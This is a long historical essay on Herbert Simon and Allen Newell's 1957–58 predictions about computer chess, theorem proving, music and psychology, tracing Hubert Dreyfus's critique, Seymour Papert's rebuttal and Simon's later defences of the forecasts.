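# How Simon and Newell's 1958 Predictions Came to Stand for Early AI Overoptimism

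## What did Simon and Newell predict, and what came true?

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of artificial intelligence, made four predictions about computers, which Simon announced in a talk in November 1957 and both men published in January 1958. They predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, prove an important new theorem and write music that critics valued, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs. None of this had happened by November 1967. Writers on AI have cited the list ever since as a standard example of the field's early overoptimism.

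Simon had trained as a political scientist and taught at the business school of the Carnegie Institute of Technology in Pittsburgh; he later won the Nobel Prize in economics. Newell worked for Carnegie and for the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California. The IEEE Computer Society's *Herbert A. Simon* credits the two men and the programmer J. C. Shaw with the first model of human and computer problem solving based on heuristic search. A heuristic is a rule of thumb that narrows a search for a solution without guaranteeing success. For example, a chess player who looks at checks and captures first saves a lot of time but sometimes misses the best move. According to Laird and Rosenbloom's *The Research of Allen Newell* (1992), Newell took the idea from the mathematician George Pólya, all of whose classes he attended as a physics freshman.

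### The talk and its four predictions

Simon and Newell's *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958) records an address at the banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh on 14 November 1957. Operations research applies mathematics to management, and Simon told its practitioners that they had so far dealt only with well-structured problems, which people can state in numbers and solve by a known procedure. Most of what executives decide is ill-structured. In his example, someone drafting a sick-leave policy "is searching for words, not numbers". He argued that heuristic programs would let computers handle such problems.

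Then came the list, which Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints with long extracts from the rest of the address. Within ten years:

1. A digital computer would "be the world's chess champion, unless the rules bar it from competition".
2. A digital computer would "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem".
3. A digital computer would "write music that will be accepted by critics as possessing considerable aesthetic value".
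4. "Most theories in psychology" would "take the form of computer programs", or else of "qualitative statements about the characteristics of computer programs".

The fourth prediction differs from the others because it concerns what psychologists would do, not what a machine would do. It is also the one most distorted when quoted. Conversable Economist's version stops at "qualitative statements", which makes the prediction almost certain to come true, because any theory in ordinary prose would satisfy it.

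Right after the list, Simon made a larger, undated claim. He said the world already had "machines that think, that learn, and that create", and that their abilities would grow until, "in a visible future", the problems they could handle were "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied". He returned to this idea in his closing summary, which Acquisition Talk's *General AI and the principle of optimism* (2019) reprints, saying the way was now open "to make the computer coextensive with the human mind".

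The ten-year deadline applies only to the four numbered predictions, not to the "visible future" statement. Muehlhauser (2016), who reviewed past AI forecasts for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, found no explicit timeline in that statement and thought its meaning unclear, though beside the dated predictions it sounded to him like a hope for highly general AI within a few decades. The two are easy to confuse. The Conversable Economist post, for example, starts from the ten-year horizon but ends by comparing the state of AI in 2020 with the undated claim. None of the four dated predictions is about human-level AI, meaning a machine with roughly the general cognitive abilities of a person, and a computer could fulfill the first three without being any use for other work, such as drafting a sick-leave policy.

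### What Simon based them on

Simon based the forecasts on the programs that existed in 1957 and the speed at which research was moving. His main example was the Logic Theorist, which he, Newell and Shaw had written to find proofs in symbolic logic. Newell and Simon described it in *The Logic Theory Machine* (1956), a RAND report. The program worked on theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's attempt to derive mathematics from logic. It proceeded by trial and error. According to the psychologists Gigerenzer and Goldstein, in *Herbert Simon on mind as computer*, it compared the expression it had reached with the one it wanted and chose steps that reduced the difference. In the first test, Simon's wife, his children and several graduate students took the place of a computer, each acting out one subroutine.

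The Logic Theorist proved 38 of the 52 theorems its makers tried it on, according to *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965), the attack that made the predictions notorious. Dreyfus added that a program by the logician Hao Wang proved all 52 in under five minutes without heuristics. All 52 theorems were already in a book, so proving them was still far from proving an important new theorem.

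The evidence for chess was thinner. Simon said that one computer played "a pretty fair game of checkers" and that several others were programmed with the rudiments of chess. In 1956 a program at Los Alamos had beaten a beginner on a six-by-six board, and in 1957 Alex Bernstein's program for the IBM 704 played two games that Newell, Shaw and Simon rated as passable for an amateur. The three men did not publish their own chess program, NSS, until 1958. For music, Simon cited the ILLIAC, a University of Illinois computer that composed in the counterpoint of Palestrina. A competent judge had told him that the results were "aesthetically interesting". He also mentioned a program that learned to tell the letters A and O apart, and a computer that designed small electric motors for a manufacturer.

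Simon warned his audience that successful heuristic programs were "still very few". But he attached no probability to any of the predictions, and he left "important", "considerable" and "most" undefined. "I am willing to make the following predictions" could mean that he was nearly certain or that he was taking a gamble. So we can't check whether his confidence was reasonable, and can only ask whether each thing he predicted happened.

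### One author or two, 1957 or 1958

The "I" in that sentence is Simon, who gave the talk at the banquet. A note printed with the paper explains that he presented it but the content was joint work, and cites Genesis 27:22, where the voice is Jacob's and the hands are Esau's. Later accounts therefore differ on the year and on whom they credit. Dreyfus quoted the talk, gave the year as 1957 and named only Simon. Others cite the journal, and so give 1958 and both names. Simon treated the predictions as shared, and in the email exchange of Rapaport and Simon (1998) he wrote of "our (four) predictions", made in 1957 and published in 1958.

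The choice moves the deadline slightly but doesn't change any of the verdicts. Dreyfus put the deadline at November 1967, the tenth anniversary of the talk. William Rapaport, the computer scientist who had written to Simon, put it at 1968 in *What Is a Computer?* (2013), a University at Buffalo course page. November 1967 is the better date, because "the next ten years" began when Simon spoke.

### The first objection

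Within weeks, on 20 March 1958, the journal received a letter of complaint from Richard Bellman, the RAND mathematician who had introduced dynamic programming. Bellman's *On "Heuristic Problem Solving," by Simon and Newell* (1958) opens with mock advice for people who want to be prophets with honour in their own country, a "Principle of Optimism": "Never make negative predictions." His serious complaint was that it was "irresponsible" to say that machines think, learn and create without carefully stating what those words mean when applied to machines. Gigerenzer and Goldstein report that he saw a kind of mysticism in such language.

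Simon and Newell answered Bellman in the same issue. In their *Reply* (1958), they took him to be calling the predictions incorrect, irresponsible and sensationalist, and addressed each charge in turn. They defended their vocabulary, writing that they had offered no special definitions because they meant by the words "exactly what they mean when they denote behavior of humans". This clear answer commits them to more than Bellman had feared, since they were not speaking loosely. It does not support the figure of ten years, because a machine could think in the human sense and still play chess badly in 1967.

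Bellman's summary already got the fourth prediction slightly wrong. He described it as a forecast that most of psychology would come to depend on computers, which is a much safer claim than that psychological theories would be programs.

### How each prediction fared

| Prediction | True by November 1967? | True by December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Chess champion | No | Yes in substance, since May 1997 |
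| Important new theorem | No | Yes; the date depends on the reading |
| Music that critics value | No | Arguable; no agreed test |
| Psychological theories as programs | No | Doubtful; no agreed test |

**Chess.** Two years before the deadline, Dreyfus wrote that no program played even amateur chess. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov over six games in May 1997, 39.5 years after Simon's November 1957 prediction and about four times the ten years he allowed. (Gigerenzer and Goldstein's "three decades" is the delay after the deadline.) In a mailing-list post that autumn, *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*, Sullivan (1997) objected that the match was not for a title that a major chess organisation recognised, but granted that Kasparov was widely seen as the best human player. Simon had anticipated most of this objection in his proviso about the rules. He was forecasting playing strength,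 and he allowed for a machine that was strong enough but not permitted to compete.

Gigerenzer and Goldstein make a better point when they note that Simon expected programs to win by using expert players' heuristics, whereas Deep Blue won by sheer speed of calculation. That counts against Simon's theory of how to build intelligent machines, but not against the prediction, which did not specify a method.

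**The theorem.** In 1965 the most celebrated machine proof came from Herbert Gelernter's geometry program, which proved, without drawing any extra lines, that the base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal. The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby hailed the proof as new, but Dreyfus traced it to Pappus, around 300 AD. The theorem is even older, so neither was new. The deadline passed without a better candidate.

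After that, the date the prediction came true depends on how one reads "discover", "prove" and "important". In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map on which neighbouring regions must differ. The theorem was important, and a computer checked far too many cases to check by hand. But people had conjectured the theorem in the nineteenth century, and Appel and Haken devised the argument that determined which cases to check. Anyone who accepts this as a computer's proof can say the prediction came true after about nineteen years.

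In 1996 a program at Argonne National Laboratory found a proof itself, settling the Robbins problem, a question from the 1930s about whether a certain short set of axioms defines Boolean algebra. Sullivan thought this the closest match available in 1997, but objected that the program "did not 'discover' this theorem", since Herbert Robbins had posed the question. That may be too strict. Simon had praised the Logic Theorist for discovering *proofs*, and if he meant only that in the prediction, the Robbins result meets both the "discover" and "prove" requirements. It less clearly meets the "important" requirement, because the problem was famous among logicians but little known outside their field.

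By 2026 the prediction had plainly come true, despite these earlier reservations. That May, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to "OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning..." (The Decoder, May 2026). Erdős had asked the question, but the model's answer was the opposite of his conjecture, so even "discover" fits fairly well. On this strictest reading, the prediction took 68.5 years to come true, nearly seven times Simon's estimate.

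**Music.** Simon did not say which critics, how many, or how much value is "considerable". It is also unclear who composed the piece, because a person writes the program, picks the music it learns from and usually decides which results the public hears. A critic who admires the piece may be admiring that person's work. In another 1958 paper, which Dreyfus quotes, Newell, Shaw and Simon used looser wording that required only that the music be "regarded as aesthetically significant" and did not mention critics.

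The ILLIAC's counterpoint had not won over critics at large by 1967. The evidence for later music is mixed. New Music USA's essay *Emily Doesn't Care If You Listen* credits the composing program Emily Howell with "a certain amount of popular acceptance" through concerts and record sales. That is success with listeners, but Simon's prediction was about critics. A 2019 post on Acquisition Talk, a defence procurement blog, expressed doubt that anyone listened to computer music at all.

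**Psychology.** *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving* (Newell, Shaw and Simon, 1958) makes fairly clear what Simon and Newell had in mind. It says a theory should predict how a problem solver will perform on a given task and identify the processes and mechanisms that produce the performance. A program that solves the task as people do meets both requirements, and Simon maintained for the rest of his life that such a program is itself the theory, not just a metaphor for one.

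Few psychologists in 1967 were writing theories of this kind. Gigerenzer and Goldstein read the 1960s annual reports of Harvard's Center for Cognitive Studies, where the new approach was welcome, and found few papers on computer simulation. As late as 1969, the centre had run no simulations of thinking. Part of the trouble was practical. In 1965–66 its computer ran for an average of 83 hours a week, and debugging and maintenance took 56 of them. Even at Carnegie, Simon recalled, most of the younger psychologists he tried to recruit "did not become believers".

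They judge that the prediction failed, though the idea behind it spread widely once personal computers reached psychology laboratories in the late 1970s. To score it firmly for the present day, someone would have to count psychological theories and have a rule for deciding which are really about programs. Sullivan gave up on the word "most" in 1997 because psychology is too diverse, and said only that computer models of thought had become influential. They had, but a theory can treat the mind as a kind of computer without being written as a program.

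## How did Hubert Dreyfus use the predictions against AI?

Hubert Dreyfus, who taught philosophy at MIT, used the 1958 predictions to judge the whole field of AI. He gave an informal talk at RAND in August 1964 and turned it into *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, which RAND issued in December 1965. In it, he complained that philosophers were arguing about whether robots could think or love without asking whether computers could yet do simple things, such as play games or read sentences. He thought the press and some researchers had given philosophers the impression that computers already could, or soon would. As his first example, he quoted Simon's "visible future" statement and all four predictions. He hoped that AI researchers would meet in November 1967 "to measure their vision against reality". With two years to go, he thought it was too early for a final verdict, but that the predictions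 could already be compared with progress so far.

Seymour Papert, an AI researcher at MIT, wrote a long and angry reply, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, in a draft memo dated January 1968. He said he was disputing only the quality of Dreyfus's facts and arguments, not his conclusions. Some of his corrections are decisive, but others answer only part of Dreyfus's charge.

### The chess program's record

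Dreyfus began his account of computer chess in 1955, when Newell surveyed the difficulties and wrote that nobody could predict whether his suggested mechanisms would work. In 1958, Newell, Shaw and Simon described the NSS chess program and warned that they had not fully debugged it and could say little about its behaviour, though they thought it good in the opening. In another paper that year they announced, "We have written a program that plays chess", and predicted that "only moderate extrapolation" from existing programs would supply the problem-solving power they still needed.

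According to Dreyfus, the program played five or six poor but legal games. In the last official one, in October 1960, a ten-year-old novice beat it in 35 moves. Its reputation grew anyway. In 1959 Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, told a philosophy conference that chess machines could answer a master's moves with textbook replies into the middle game. At the same conference, the philosopher Michael Scriven said that machines were "already capable of a good game".

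Papert pointed out that Dreyfus had left out the next sentence, where Wiener said that when the machines go wrong "they will go very wrong and commit absurdities". Wiener had been contrasting weak chess programs with strong checkers programs. Papert also argued that the program that lost to the ten-year-old had played so few games that it was almost certainly full of bugs, so its defeat showed little about what a corrected version could do.

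That is a fair defence of computer chess, but it doesn't help Simon's forecast. Programs too rough for their losses to count couldn't support a prediction that a computer would become world champion. A chess player quoted in the Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* recalled laughing at the prediction because he saw nothing in the published accounts of the program that resembled master-level play.

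### Did Simon hide the difficulties?

Dreyfus also questioned the honesty of Newell, Shaw and Simon. He wrote that they "kept silent" while their program was losing, and that when they spoke again, in October 1962, they reported none of their disappointments. Instead, he said, Simon announced a program that would play "highly creative" chess endings, with combinations "as difficult as any that have been recorded in chess history". The program considered only attacks in which every move gave check, which greatly reduces the number of moves to examine. Dreyfus complained that Simon mentioned this restriction but did not emphasise it. He concluded that the article "gives the impression that the chess prediction is almost realized".

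Dreyfus had misdescribed the article. In *Trial and error search in solving difficult problems*, Simon and Simon (1962) set out to explain how great chess players find their moves, and their summary put the word "program" in quotation marks. As Papert explained, the "program" was a set of rules for human subjects to follow. The experiment used no chess-playing computer and tested whether those rules led to the right moves in positions from chess books. The positions came from the middle game, not the endgame, and the article mentioned the role of checks in four places. Simon did suggest that similar rules would work more widely, but a reader who understood the experiment could not have taken it for a nearly finished champion chess program.

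Papert added that a frank account of machine chess appeared in February 1963, only four months later. It rated the Los Alamos program, Bernstein's program and NSS as all roughly "mediocre". Dreyfus himself quoted this verdict a few pages after accusing the three men of silence. Both he and Papert treated the account as the group's joint statement, although Dreyfus's own bibliography lists Newell as the sole author. Newell had also written a report in December 1962 on unsolved problems in the group's programs, and Dreyfus praised the report for "a candor rare in the field".

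These reports rule out a cover-up by the group as a whole, though they are weaker evidence about Simon personally. The group was slow to publish bad news, since the verdict on chess came more than two years after the loss to the ten-year-old, but Dreyfus did not show that anyone had tried to hide it.

### The geometry proof

Dreyfus found the same kind of exaggeration in the search for an important new theorem, citing Ashby's praise for the isosceles-triangle proof. Ashby had written that the greatest mathematicians of two thousand years had failed to notice the proof, and Dreyfus said that a "naive reader" would assume the theorem was important.

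Papert went back to Ashby's review and found that Dreyfus had cut a sentence. In it Ashby called the proof "bewilderingly ingenious yet so simple" that it took about three lines. He was praising its simplicity, not claiming that the theorem was deep. The proof works like this:

1. Take a triangle ABC in which AB = AC, and compare it with its own mirror image, ACB.
2. Side AB matches side AC, angle A matches itself, and side AC matches side AB.
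3. The two triangles are therefore congruent, so angle B equals angle C.

The usual school proof first draws an extra line from the top of the triangle to the base.

The proof probably came from people working by hand, not from Gelernter's program. By Papert's account, the AI researcher Marvin Minsky proposed rules for a geometry program at a summer meeting at Dartmouth College in 1956. Before any such program existed, people applied the rules to this theorem by hand and arrived at the mirror-image proof. As the story spread, people came to say that a computer had invented the proof. Gelernter later built Minsky's rules into a program, but his papers do not mention this proof. Dreyfus listed one of those papers in his bibliography but still repeated Ashby's mistake.

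He also ignored the harder theorems that the program proved. One was that the line through the midpoints of a trapezoid's two diagonals, extended to meet a side, cuts that side in half. This is still school geometry, so Dreyfus was right that machines were a long way from proving an important new theorem.

Papert argued that if AI's leaders were overselling their work, Dreyfus could have quoted one of them instead of Ashby, who did not work on computer programs. Dreyfus had a better example elsewhere in his report. Gelernter had written in 1960 that few experts would dispute that machines would be "proving interesting theorems in number theory three years hence". Gelernter built such programs himself, and his forecast had failed by 1963.

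### From slow progress to a limit

Dreyfus thought chess and theorem proving followed a pattern found throughout AI, in which early success led to optimism and then to stagnation. Machine translation was his clearest case. Anthony Oettinger of Harvard produced a mechanical Russian–English dictionary in 1954, and over the next ten years five US government agencies spent about $16 million on translation research. By 1963 Oettinger called the outlook for fully automatic, high-quality translation "grim". Forecasts for reading machines also slipped. In August 1957 one researcher expected that within about two years a device would be able to read a whole page at a glance. In 1959 the best estimates were another five years, and in 1963 Oettinger still did not foresee a machine that could handle varied print.

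Dreyfus stressed that he measured failure "solely against the expectations of those working in the field", which is why the 1958 predictions were so useful to him. Without them, the programs of 1965 might have looked like a reasonable start for a field about ten years old.

Dreyfus explained the stagnation by describing what people do that programs did not. In one of his examples, a chess player thinking aloud notices that an opposing rook is undefended, then works out move by move how to attack it. Dreyfus called the second step "counting out" and accepted that computers could do it. But he thought a vague awareness of the whole board had drawn the player's attention to the rook, and that the player had not checked every piece in turn, even unconsciously. He called this awareness "fringe consciousness" and argued that programs without it would run into an exponentially growing number of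 moves.

He used such cases to divide intelligent activity into four kinds. In his view, digital computers could manage rote association and simple formal tasks, such as elementary logic and checkers, but could manage complex formal tasks, such as chess, only to a small extent. Informal activity, including the use of everyday language, was "totally intractable". Dreyfus allowed that some other kind of machine, more like the brain, might succeed. But he thought that for digital computers "the boundary is near", and he compared AI researchers to alchemists who had obtained quicksilver from what looked like dirt and then spent centuries failing to make gold. He wrote that anyone who accepted empirical evidence "has only to look at the promises and the results".

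### The Mac Hack game

By the time Papert replied, Dreyfus had lost a chess game to Mac Hack VI, a program by the MIT programmer Richard Greenblatt. *The chess game “Hubert Dreyfus vs. Mac Hack Ⅵ” (1967) annotated* (2017) dates the game to 1967. This fits Papert's statement that it took place after the RAND report came out and while a later Dreyfus paper was in press. Papert said he had arranged the game. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, Greenblatt remembered a colleague named Sussman bringing Dreyfus over.

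Accounts of the game also differ. Papert wrote that the machine won "effortlessly", while Simon, whom the wiki also quotes, called the game "a real cliffhanger between two woodpushers". The chess coach who annotated the moves judged Dreyfus to be "simply a beginner", so beating him was not a major achievement. In a tournament in January 1967, the program lost four games and drew one, according to the anthropology blog CASTAC. The program was still much stronger than any Dreyfus had described.

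A computing newsletter reprinted the game beside a phrase from Dreyfus's 1965 report: "no chess program can play even amateur chess". Dreyfus protested that he had been stating a fact about 1965, not making a prediction. He was right, and people have misquoted him since. *MacHack Attack*, an article on Chess.com, says he asserted that no program could defeat even a ten-year-old, but he never wrote that.

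But the statement was doubtful even as a claim about 1965. Dreyfus had quoted the favourable verdict on Bernstein's two games, and a student program at MIT could beat amateurs by 1962, according to the Computer History Museum's *Getting Going*. Dreyfus had also used the weakness of chess programs as evidence that computers were close to their limit, so a much better program counted against his argument whether or not he had ruled one out.

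Papert presented Dreyfus with a dilemma about Greenblatt's chess program. If the program was a significant advance, Dreyfus's way of locating AI's limit had failed in chess and might fail elsewhere. If it was not significant because it fell short of the world championship, the "near" limit was beyond most people's ability, and AI could achieve a great deal without reaching it.

### Late or impossible?

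Papert split Dreyfus's position into three theses:

1. There is some limit to what computers can achieve in principle.
2. AI research has stagnated.
3. The limit lies only slightly beyond what programs have already done.

A missed deadline does not support the claim that there is a limit to what computers can do. Dreyfus argued for such a limit on general grounds, for example that people can respond to an indefinite number of situations while a computer has a finite number of states. The strength of that argument does not depend on whether a computer was world chess champion in November 1967. Papert added that a limit is no use to researchers unless someone can say where it is.

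The deadline is more relevant to stagnation, but it only shows that progress was slower than Simon expected. A program could improve every year and still not be champion after ten years. Papert objected that Dreyfus never said how to measure progress, and that he took most of his examples from a 1963 anthology of the field's earliest papers. Someone who read only that book would naturally see early success followed by very little.

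To conclude from a missed deadline that AI was near a limit, Dreyfus needed to show that programs had failed because of the kind of task they faced. Papert listed other possible causes: researchers might lack the right theory, the money for large projects and large memories, or enough talented programmers. He also thought it absurd to judge all possible digital computers by the "puny machines" of the first decade.

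The missed deadline is only weak evidence that championship chess was impossible for a computer. Suppose someone in 1957 thought that it was possible but so difficult that there was a 90% chance of missing the ten-year deadline. If it was impossible, the chance of missing it was 100%. The miss therefore raises the odds of "impossible" against "possible but difficult" by a factor of only 1/0.9, or about 1.1. It is strong evidence only against the view, which Simon held, that a computer would succeed on time.

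Dreyfus's best chance of showing a difference in kind was the contrast between checkers, where programs did well, and chess, where they did not. He claimed that in checkers "one can explore all possibilities to a depth of as many as twenty moves". Papert showed that this was impossible. He put the average number of legal moves at about 7 in checkers and 30 in chess, so looking *n* moves ahead produces roughly 7ⁿ or 30ⁿ sequences. For 20 moves of checkers that is about 8 × 10¹⁶, and a computer examining a million sequences a second would need some 2,500 years to choose one move. Programs therefore had to limit their search in both games, which differed in degree rather than in kind.

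Deep Blue, a digital computer, later beat the world chess champion largely by "counting out", or searching through possible moves, which Dreyfus had thought inadequate. Its win doesn't settle whether he was right about how people play.

### The predictions after the deadline

Dreyfus (1972) returned to the predictions in *What Computers Can't Do*, after the ten years were up. He wrote that the anniversary "went unnoticed" and that AI researchers had not used any of their many meetings to compare the forecasts with the results, so he did it himself. He judged that the best chess computer was "at best a class C amateur" and that an important new theorem was still a long way off. He conceded in a note that the psychology prediction had been "partially fulfilled", but he doubted that replacing behaviourist theories with computer models was an improvement.

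Dreyfus left out the music prediction. He introduced the list with the words "among other things" and gave only three items, moving psychology up to third place. He also quoted the 1958 paper in which Newell, Shaw and Simon repeated their theorem and music predictions, but removed the words about music without marking the cut. He gave no reason for either change. The omission left readers with an inaccurate quotation, though it did not make his case look stronger, since the music prediction had not come true either.

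Dreyfus thanked Papert in the acknowledgements, so he probably knew of at least some of Papert's objections, but he changed little in response. He still accused Newell, Shaw and Simon of keeping silent and left out the sentences by Ashby and Wiener. He changed the "triviality" of the geometry proof to its "simplicity". In a new note, he defended his reading of the 1962 article by objecting that Simon had generalised from forced checkmates to chess skill as a whole. This is a better criticism than the original, but it concerns a theory of human chess and does not bear on whether a computer champion was close.

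Dreyfus admitted losing to Mac Hack and called himself "a rank amateur". He suggested that embarrassment at his 1965 report had driven AI researchers to produce a competent program. The Computer History Museum gives a simpler explanation, that Greenblatt looked at the earlier MIT program and decided he could do better. Dreyfus thought Mac Hack had reached "a point of saturation", since it had lost every tournament game in the previous two years.

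The book had stronger evidence of overclaiming than the report. In October 1968 Donald Michie, a leader of British AI, had written that "today machines can play chess at championship level", which was plainly false. In November 1966, a year before the deadline for Simon's chess prediction, Papert had told a RAND symposium that the prediction was reasonable as a statement of "a possible goal for the near future". He was treating a forecast with a fixed date as an aspiration.

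There was also better evidence of stagnation. In 1966 a report from the National Academy of Sciences found no "immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation". In 1967 Newell and his colleague George Ernst retired the General Problem Solver, the more ambitious successor to the Logic Theorist. They wrote that larger memories would help but that "conceptual difficulties would remain". This partly answers Papert's point about puny machines, because the program's own builders said its problems went beyond the hardware.

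But Dreyfus still treated missed forecasts as signs of a limit. He now called it "an empirical question" how far heuristic programs could go in complex formal tasks, but cited "the failure to produce a chess champion" as evidence of trouble. He also quietly moved checkers into the same category as chess, which weakened his argument, because a category that included a strong checkers program could hardly show that chess was out of reach. In the closing pages he changed "the promises and the results" to "the predictions and the results", though he added that the results in translation were damning even if there had been only hopes.

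Dreyfus's treatment of the predictions stayed in print for decades because the later MIT Press edition, *What Computers Still Can't Do*, kept the original introduction and Part I. When the philosopher Bernard Williams reviewed the 1972 book in The New York Review of Books, he granted that the early forecasts might have been "wildly overoptimistic" but found it uninteresting to hear the chess story about the ten-year-old again. Dreyfus replied in a letter to the magazine by citing James Lighthill, a mathematician whom a British research council had asked to assess AI. Lighthill found the previous 25 years of work somewhat encouraging for highly specialised programs but "wholly discouraging" for general-purpose ones. This was stronger evidence of stagnation than a missed deadline because Lighthill had examined the research itself.

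## How did Simon defend the predictions, and what have historians made of them?

Simon defended the predictions until at least 1998, three years before his death. At different times he argued that most of them had come true on schedule, that only the date was wrong, and that a science needs bold forecasts.

At first Simon went further. In 1958 he, Newell and Shaw wrote that "only moderate extrapolation" was still needed, which made it sound as if the hard part were over. Two years later he made a forecast far broader than any of the four predictions.

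### "Any work that a man can do"

In 1960 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of "doing any work that a man can do". Writers often quote this as a prediction of human-level AI by 1980. Muehlhauser doubts that reading, because Simon immediately explained which jobs people would keep.

Simon's explanation used comparative advantage, the economists' principle that work goes to whoever is relatively better at it. Suppose that in an hour a machine can type 50 letters or clear two plots of rough ground, while a person can type one letter or clear one plot. The machine is better at both jobs, but in the time it takes to clear a plot it could type 25 letters, while the person could type only one. More therefore gets done if the machine types and the person clears. Simon expected people to keep their greatest advantage in work such as operating earth-moving equipment, in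 some "nonprogrammed problem solving" and in face-to-face service. He thought they would be "somewhat less involved" in an organisation's daily work and somewhat more involved in maintaining the system that did it.

This context changes less than it seems to, because comparative advantage applies even when a machine does everything better. Simon could list jobs that people would keep and still believe that machines could do them. He also separated the two claims, beginning one sentence with "Technologically" and the next with "Economically". The technological claim is as sweeping as his critics say, but he did not forecast the end of human work. The word "somewhat" is odd, since cheap machines that could do any job would surely have changed working life more than that. He may have been picturing something well short of human-level AI.

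Pamela McCorduck, who interviewed Simon for her history of AI, *Machines Who Think*, slightly misstates the forecast in her later memoir, *This Could Be Important*. She dates it to 1965, when Simon reprinted it, which moves the deadline from 1980 to 1985. She also says he claimed that a machine *would* do any job a human could do, when he had said only that it would be capable of doing so. Her verdict, "not in twenty years; not in fifty", holds for both versions.

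After 1980, Simon still made the general claim, but without a date. In a magazine interview, *Computer intelligence* (Staples, 1983), he said he saw "no discernible limits" to what people could program computers to do.

### Only the date was wrong

Simon rarely argued with his critics in print. In a 1977 letter to his daughter, reprinted in his autobiography, *Models of My Life* (Simon, 1991), he explained that he saw the dispute over AI as essentially religious for Dreyfus and for the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, and saw no point in arguing with a man about his religion. He and Newell preferred to answer by building programs and models. When the psychologist Ulric Neisser argued in 1963 that computers could not respond to emotions or pursue several goals at once, Simon responded with a model, published in 1967, of how emotion and motivation might control thought.

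A working program is a good answer to the objection that something is impossible, but not to the objection that it is late. The MIT sociologist Sherry Turkle (1991) complained in *Dangerous Thoughts . . . And Machines With Big Ideas*, her New York Times review of Simon's autobiography, that he "barely acknowledges the four decades of controversy" around him. But in a short interview printed with the review, Simon said he still felt good about the chess prediction: "Only the time frame was a bit short."

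By 1991, more than 33 years had passed and no computer was champion. Simon could have said the same thing whether a computer was going to become champion in 1997 or 2097. Saying in 1957 that a computer would *someday* be champion was worthwhile, since plenty of people doubted it. But the ten-year limit made the prediction daring, and Simon was now treating it as a detail.

### Three out of four?

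Simon gave his fullest defence in a June 1994 interview with Doug Stewart for the magazine *Omni*. When Stewart brought up AI's rosy predictions, Simon volunteered his own and said that all but the chess prediction had come true within the ten years, though one could "quibble about the word most" in the psychology prediction. He also loosened the original wording. The music now only had to be "of aesthetic interest", whereas in 1957 critics had to grant it "considerable aesthetic value". The theorem had to be "significant" but no longer had to be new.

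Stewart suggested that the verdict on the music was subjective. Simon replied that he had played records of the *Illiac Suite* and the *Computer Cantata*, composed by computer at Illinois, to several professional musicians without telling them what they were hearing, and that they had found the music aesthetically interesting. Hiding the source was sensible, because the musicians might have marked the pieces down for coming from a machine. But Simon had already reported in the 1957 talk, which Conversable Economist reprints, that a competent judge found the ILLIAC's music "aesthetically interesting", so by that standard the prediction had come true before he made it.

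His case on psychology has a similar weakness. As evidence, he said that psychologists widely accepted the General Problem Solver and a number of other programs. But he had predicted that most psychological theories would be programs. Predicting that some would be would have meant little, because by 1957 he and Newell were already treating the Logic Theorist as one. His autobiography also contradicts his timing. In it he called progress at Carnegie "agonizingly slow" while most American psychologists remained behaviourists, who studied stimulus and response and avoided talk of mental processes. He placed the great success of his approach in the 1970s, and added that one of the two main branches of the new cognitive psychology had little or no commitment to computer simulation.

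Simon did not say which theorem he had in mind. The Logic Theorist had found one proof much simpler than the version in *Principia Mathematica*, and Bertrand Russell was "delighted" when Simon wrote to tell him. But that was in September 1957, two months before the talk. Stephen Kleene, the editor of the *Journal of Symbolic Logic*, rejected the group's paper on the proof, which listed the program as a co-author, because the result was not new.

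Simon also told Stewart that AI's supposed record of disappointment was "a myth that Mr. Dreyfus began promulgating back in the Seventies", though Dreyfus in fact began in 1965. Simon said the field had advanced steadily for 35 years, judged by the amount of research published, and that physics too had had a few great years separated by long stretches of confusion. This is a reasonable reply to the charge of stagnation, but it has no bearing on whether the four predictions came true, and papers measure activity better than progress.

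Simon admitted that he had been wrong about chess, saying, "I was off by a factor of four." He now said a computer champion would take 40 years instead of ten. This new forecast was very good, since 40 years from the talk was November 1997 and Deep Blue won in May of that year.

Some retellings repeat Simon's factor of four but change what it measures. Encyclopedia.com's *A Prediction Ahead of its Time*, for example, says he predicted that a computer would beat "a grand master", which is a much easier target. Simon wrote in 1991 that the best programs had reached grandmaster strength.

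### Did the forecast spur anyone on?

Simon's "alibi" for the chess date, as he called it, was that he had expected computer chess to excite researchers into putting far more effort into it than they did. The original prediction contained no such condition, and extra effort probably would not have been enough. The RAND computer on which his group planned to play chess had 4,096 words of fast memory and about 10,000 more on a slower drum. Deep Blue examined billions of positions for each move. More programmers in the 1960s could not have closed that gap. Simon would have needed a program selective enough that it hardly had to search, and nobody knew how to write one.

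He gave a different defence to Hans Berliner, the chess player who had laughed at the prediction. The Chessprogramming wiki reprints Berliner's recollection that, whenever he raised the subject, Simon said such predictions mattered because they "galvanized the field toward certain important goals". Simon compared them to Leonardo da Vinci's drawings of human flight.

The two defences conflict. If the prediction spurred the field, effort on computer chess should have risen, but Simon blamed the prediction's failure on that effort not having risen enough. The comparison with Leonardo doesn't help much either, because a drawing of a flying machine sets a goal without a date.

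Simon did help computer chess by recruiting and teaching people, which he could have done without predicting a date. Berliner says that Greenblatt's program encouraged him to write one of his own. But when he mentioned this to Simon at a meeting in 1967, Simon urged him to visit Carnegie Mellon, and he enrolled there two years later. The university became a centre of computer chess, where Berliner worked on the program HiTech. Murray Campbell, later one of IBM's Deep Blue researchers, was also part of the chess group there. George Baylor, another of Simon's students, thought Simon would have liked him to keep working on chess because Simon "was stuck with his prediction".

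### Did Deep Blue prove him right?

Simon commented on the match within months. *The Implications of Kasparov Vs. Deep Blue* (Seirawan, Simon and Munakata, 1997) contains two essays. In the first, the grandmaster Yasser Seirawan concluded that a computer had matched a human's mental faculties through "brute calculating ability". In the second, Simon and the computer scientist Toshinori Munakata gave much more of the credit to knowledge of chess.

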